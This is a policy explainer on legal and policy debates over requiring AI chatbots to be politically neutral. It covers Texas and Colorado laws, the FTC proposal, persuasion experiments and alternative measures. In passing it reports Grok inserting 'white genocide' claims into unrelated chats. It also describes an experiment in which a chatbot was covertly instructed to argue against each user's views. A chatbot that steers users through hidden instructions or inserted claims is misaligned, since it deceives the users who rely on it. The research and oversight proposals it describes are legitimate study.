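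In May, the legislature replaced the act with one that lacks many of the provisions xAI had challenged. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that this may make some or all of the claims moot. As of mid-November, the only later step on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket was a lawyer's withdrawal in October, and no judge had ruled on xAI's speech claims.

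### The introduced Texas clause in court

The viewpoint clause in HB 149 as introduced covered far more than chatbots. For example, it would have applied to an online bank that used AI to "debank", or close the accounts of, customers who supported one party. Closing an account is conduct, and the First Amendment would probably not have stopped Texas from forbidding it. Enough applications like this could have saved the clause from a facial challenge. An AI company would then have had to ask a court to block the clause only where it applied to chatbots.

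The deleted post would have been the easiest case for a company to win. Subsection (b) copied its main verbs from HB 20, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody* that Texas would lose if a large platform had applied its own published standards to its main feed.

**The refused speech** would have been a closer case. Fining a company until its chatbot writes speeches for a candidate resembles the compulsion in *303 Creative*, and Texas would have had to convince the court that the chatbot was more like a word processor than a ghostwriter. Texas would have had a better chance if a faulty filter had caused the refusal, because nobody at the company would have decided to refuse that candidate.

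The Texas definition, however, covered only intentional limitations, which are the deliberate choices that *Moody* protects most clearly. The intent requirement, which legislators usually add to make a law fairer, excluded accidental limitations, where the state had the most room to act. Subsection (b) did cover accidental limitations, but mainly on services that moderate users' posts, where companies' editorial rights are best established.

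The Texas definition did not cover the one-sided answer about tariffs. If the legislature had extended the clause to cover it, the state would have been ordering a company to add opposing arguments to its own text, as Florida did to the *Miami Herald*.

Texas's best chance against a chatbot company would have been a complaint about a closed account. If a company sold subscriptions to Democrats and canceled those of Republicans, the state could require equal service without dictating what the chatbot says. The company would have a stronger defense if it had closed an account because of what the user asked the chatbot to write.

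A company could also have challenged the clause as vague. The bill did not define intent or what counted as a single violation, and the list of verbs in subsection (b) ended with a catch-all, so a company could not have known what it had to change or how large a fine it risked.

A judge might never have reached these questions. Courts prefer to read a statute narrowly when that avoids a constitutional ruling, and section 551.151, the bill's safeguard for free speech, made a narrow reading easy. Under that reading, Texas would have kept its ban, but the attorney general could not have enforced it against what a chatbot wrote.

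## The policy case for and against a neutrality duty

Courts could uphold a neutrality duty even if it were bad policy. Whether it is good policy depends on how much harm chatbots' political slant does and on how officials would use the power to correct it.

### The supporters' case

A few companies run the most widely used chatbots, which answer political questions in private. Other people can't see and argue about a chatbot's explanation of tariffs the way they can a newspaper's front page. Americans also rely on AI for financial, legal and medical guidance, as FDD points out, and may therefore trust its political answers too.

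Users can't see the design choices behind an answer. In a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), the FTC warns that companies may be tempted to steer their systems away from what consumers expect. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Those insertions were obvious, but a more careful company might steer users less noticeably by only emphasizing some arguments over others.

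Chatbots can also persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI told to change people's minds did so better than champion debaters. They point out that this could give great power to the companies that build the models, which can decide "which positions their models will, and will not, argue for". The companies would have this power "even when access among users is perfectly equal", because two rival campaigns could subscribe to the same chatbot and only one get its full help. This is a good argument for a duty of equal help, and it applies even if voters never ask chatbots political questions.

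### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Polls before the 2026 midterms found that a minority of Americans used or expected to use AI to learn about politics. In one, 21 percent of US adults had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a May survey of 1,892 people, 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 62 percent for friends, family or colleagues (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). In a March survey, about 56 percent of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, but 37 percent said they would be comfortable letting one help them choose a candidate (Verasight, *Views on AI in elections*, 2026).

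Politics makes up a small share of what people type to chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent (roughly 1,275) concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent (roughly 25) asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category covering politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75 percent.

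The polls and the traffic figures are compatible. Someone who has 200 conversations with a chatbot and asks about a ballot measure in one of them counts toward AP-NORC's 21 percent, but only half a percent of that person's conversations are political. A slanted chatbot can therefore reach many voters, but most of them will see little of the slant.

### What the persuasion experiments show about slant

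Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. Without limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

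The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of ordinary slant, because the researchers told the AI to persuade people about a particular policy, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A chatbot that favors one party while explaining tariffs in one paragraph has far less opportunity to persuade. The results are more relevant to equal help. A campaign that can't get a chatbot to argue its case has to use human persuaders, who were less effective than the AI by about 4 to 8 points immediately and 1.5 points months later.

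Velez and colleagues came closer to testing a hidden slant. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

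The hidden arguments had a very small effect. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved the result by about 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also weak. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

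The experiment still differs from ordinary slant in two important ways. The chatbot opposed each user's opinion, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other, while a slanted chatbot would push everyone the same way. The experiment also covered only one policy, while a general lean to the left or right could affect every political answer, although that would make the lean easier for auditors to detect.

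A side experiment in the same study is more relevant because it comes close to comparing a slanted answer with one that satisfies an equal-weight rule. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a more positive view to some and a balanced account of the pros and cons to others.

| What the chatbot did | Change in attitudes, in standard deviations |
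| --- | --- |
| Slipped in arguments about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Gave a positive account of social media instead of a balanced one | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

The slanted account of social media had about five times the effect of the hidden arguments, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. But the participants hadn't chosen the subject, and social media divides the parties much less than abortion or immigration does. In Yujin Potter's 2024 experiment, conversations with language models moved people up to two points toward Biden, which also suggests that slant has a small effect when people discuss politics.

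If a chatbot's slant moved support for a candidate by 1 point among the 21 percent of adults in AP-NORC's poll, support among all adults would move by about 0.2 points, and the gap between two candidates by about 0.4. That could decide a very close election but not most others. Supporters therefore have a stronger case when they argue for fairness to users and campaigns than when they warn that chatbots will decide elections.

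### Who opposes a neutrality duty

The critics agree on much less than their shared opposition to the FTC's proposal suggests.

**Free-speech groups** include the ACLU, The Future of Free Speech (a think tank at Vanderbilt University), and the coalition of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The coalition accepts a good deal of regulation. It defends Colorado's AI law against the FTC and supports disclosure rules and competition enforcement.

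**Free-market groups** include the Cato Institute, TechFreedom, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and Americans for Prosperity, which objected to the Texas viewpoint clause itself. Like the FTC, Cato dislikes Colorado's law, but it thinks the agency is repeating the state's mistake. Purnell and Thierer (2026) take a similar position in *Comments of the R Street Institute*.

Trade associations represent companies that would have to comply. NetChoice opposed the Texas clause, and BSA objected to a draft federal contract term that would have required vendors to guarantee neutrality. Their predictions about cost may be right, but they are worth checking because the associations have a financial interest.

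These objections differ from earlier criticism of HB 1709, Representative Capriglione's first AI bill, though people sometimes confuse the two. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) quotes a policy manager at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, who complained that the bill added a third layer of antidiscrimination regulation. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, objected to its paperwork. Both made these criticisms before Capriglione had proposed the viewpoint clause.

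### Official pressure and the next government

The FTC can change a company's behavior without winning a case because its investigations are expensive. The three free-speech groups expect companies to adjust their chatbots to avoid an investigation, even if the companies think the agency's legal theory is weak. According to Techdirt, a former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked the agency to publish a quarterly "schedule of values" telling companies which ideologies to support.

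Outside AI, the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of news could deceive users, the Cato Institute notes. No statute requires a news app to be politically balanced.

The three groups also expect officials to enforce a rule unevenly. They cite three episodes from 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler", brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and praised Elon Musk extravagantly. They say that the FTC took no action over any of them, and that the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" episode. By contrast, President Trump called Anthropic a radical-left company and ordered agencies to stop using its products, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk.

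This comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Trump objected to the terms Anthropic set for military use of its models, not to the political slant of their answers. All three Grok episodes also happened before the FTC published its theory of ideological steering. But the agency says the theory only explains existing law. If so, it could have investigated Grok at the time.

Whoever wins the next election would inherit the power to enforce a neutrality duty. The groups imagine a future FTC deciding that a chatbot's treatment of climate science or American history deceives consumers, and Cato imagines one objecting to a company's emphasis on biological sex over gender identity. Purnell and Thierer think future administrations would "undoubtedly" use the power against views they oppose. This is a prediction, but the organizations making it disagree about much else, and supporters of the present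 proposal have the most reason to take it seriously.

If the duty is one of accuracy, the danger already exists under the current government. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. As the three groups point out, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim". A chatbot that repeats the committee's conclusion follows the best evidence but contradicts a US health agency. A company facing an accuracy rule might reasonably worry about which standard the government would apply.

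Supporters could reduce these risks by giving enforcement to courts or a bipartisan body, defining violations narrowly, and requiring officials to publish the test they use. Each safeguard would also make the duty slower to enforce and easier to evade.

### Effects on companies and their models

A neutrality duty might lead companies to make their chatbots avoid politics, as Anthropic once did with campaign material. Nobody can yet measure how far they would go, but this would hurt some groups more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. If chatbots stopped writing political material, those rivals could still pay professionals to write it.

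Cato adds that a company might delay improvements because users who preferred the old version of a model could see any change as steering. It cites Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which sends some requests on dangerous subjects to a less capable model, a practice Cato thinks the FTC could treat as deception. The example is weak, since the FTC's proposal exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, and companies can disclose their other limits.

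#### Small developers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose an outside audit and the related legal work cost $400,000 a year. That is 8 percent of $5 million in annual revenue, but 0.004 percent of $10 billion. A small company that builds its product on another developer's model would also struggle to fix a slant that came from the model's training.

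Critics provide little direct evidence of how burdensome a neutrality duty would be. Purnell and Thierer warn about the cost to startups of complying with different laws in every state. Their argument would apply to neutrality only if several states adopted conflicting versions of the duty. Ball argued that HB 1709 would have companies constantly updating their impact assessments, because they modify frontier models almost monthly. A neutrality law that required a new bias audit after every significant change would create the same problem.

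Lawmakers can exempt small businesses, as Capriglione did in HB 1709 but not in HB 149. Cost is therefore a stronger reason to draft the duty carefully than to reject it.

#### Chatbots with an open point of view

A Catholic diocese might want a chatbot that answers questions about abortion according to church teaching, and a socialist magazine might want one that criticizes capitalism. The three groups object that even an evenly enforced neutrality rule would bar both. Such a rule would also prevent the market from offering the variety of chatbots that some researchers recommend to approximate neutrality.

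An exemption for chatbots that disclose their viewpoint, similar to the one the FTC offers, would solve most of this problem. But the company behind a large general-purpose chatbot could then claim the same exemption by adding a notice, and the duty to be neutral would become a duty to disclose any slant. Supporters who mainly object to secrecy could accept that, but those who object to the influence of a few companies could not, because an openly slanted chatbot can still reach millions of people.

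### Alternatives to a neutrality duty

Other measures deal with parts of the problem:

| Measure | Exposes a hidden instruction | Reduces slant from training | Risk of political misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality duty | If investigators can get the company's records | If tests can identify it | High |
| Published system prompts | Yes, if the company publishes the real one | No | Low |
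| Published test results | Sometimes | Indirectly, by embarrassing the company | Moderate if officials choose the test |
| User choice and education | Rarely | Only if users notice and switch | Very low |
| Competition enforcement | No | Only if new rivals lean differently | Moderate, since officials choose whom to sue |
| Limits on government pressure | No | No | Reduces the risk |

#### Publishing prompts and test results

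Velez and colleagues created their hidden slant with a single undisclosed change to the chatbot's instructions. A company required to publish its system prompt would have to either reveal such a change or publish a false prompt. The FTC could treat a false prompt as ordinary deception, since investigators could compare it with the real one. But publication wouldn't reveal a slant that a model learned in training, and researchers still disagree about how reliably written instructions control a model's behavior.

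Tests can reveal slant from training, although the results depend on the method. The three groups would not yet require companies to publish test results, but suggest using them to support claims that companies already make. For example, a company that advertised its chatbot as politically balanced would need results to back this up. This approach avoids a legal definition of neutrality, but it places no duty on companies that make no such claim.

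A hidden slant has to appear in a chatbot's answers to have any effect, so Velez and colleagues think independent auditors could also detect one by sending the same prompts repeatedly and watching for answers that become more political.

#### User choice and education

Purnell and Thierer compare AI to video games, whose buyers can read reviews before choosing. They note that people can already use public tests of chatbots, such as the Washington Post's, to choose a model. Cato would also have the FTC teach people how to evaluate AI answers instead of judging the answers itself.

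The experiments give these ideas mixed support. Users of the chatbot with hidden arguments rated it slightly more biased than other users rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that slants its chatbot may therefore lose customers eventually. But during the eight weeks, these users trusted their chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people can hardly tell when a persuader is making things up, a problem that education has to overcome.

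Switching may also be inconvenient, because a chatbot that remembers months of conversations is more useful than a new one. Velez and colleagues dealt with this by asking participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot. A rule that made such transfers easy would help dissatisfied users leave and wouldn't require anyone to define bias.

#### Competition policy

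If the problem is that a few companies have too much influence, competition law addresses it more directly than a neutrality duty would. The three groups and Szóka and colleagues all cite competition law as a lawful tool. Regulators could block mergers or stop a dominant company from shutting out rivals, regardless of how its chatbot answers political questions.

Competition cases take years, though, and more chatbots would not necessarily mean more viewpoints. In the 2025 ratings study, Americans rated nearly all the models as left-leaning on most of the questions. New companies that train on similar text and hire similar raters might produce chatbots with similar slants. Competition would help most if it let in developers that wanted their chatbots to have a different slant.

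#### Limits on government pressure

The censorship section of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress from March 2026, opens by calling on the federal government to prevent the use of AI systems "to silence or censor lawful political expression or dissent". That could be a reason to regulate companies, but both of the section's recommendations restrict the government. One would ban federal officials from coercing technology companies for partisan or ideological ends. The other would let Americans seek redress when agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or "dictate the information" the platforms provide.

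According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026), the section responds to conservatives' complaints that technology companies are biased against them, which the companies deny. Restraining officials would address such a bias only if government pressure caused it, not if it came from a company's own raters or training text.

The framework would also make neutrality laws harder for states to pass. It recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general consumer-protection laws and set rules for their own use of AI. Such a law would probably invalidate a duty on developers like the one in the first draft of HB 149, but a state could still sue a company for lying about its chatbot.

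Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) called the recommendation on redress surprising and ironic, because the administration had recently tried to force Anthropic to provide certain outputs. The FTC's proposal creates a similar tension. If an agency threatened a company over "ideological" answers, the company could argue that the agency was trying to dictate information, which the White House wants Congress to prevent.

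In June, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines, the JAWBONE Act. According to the three groups, it would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce AI providers to add, alter or remove generated speech. Courts would have to distinguish coercion from legitimate enforcement, which is difficult because an agency can use the same subpoena to investigate a false advertisement or to frighten a company it dislikes. Because the bill covers only federal officials, a company facing threats from a state attorney general would have to rely on the First Amendment.
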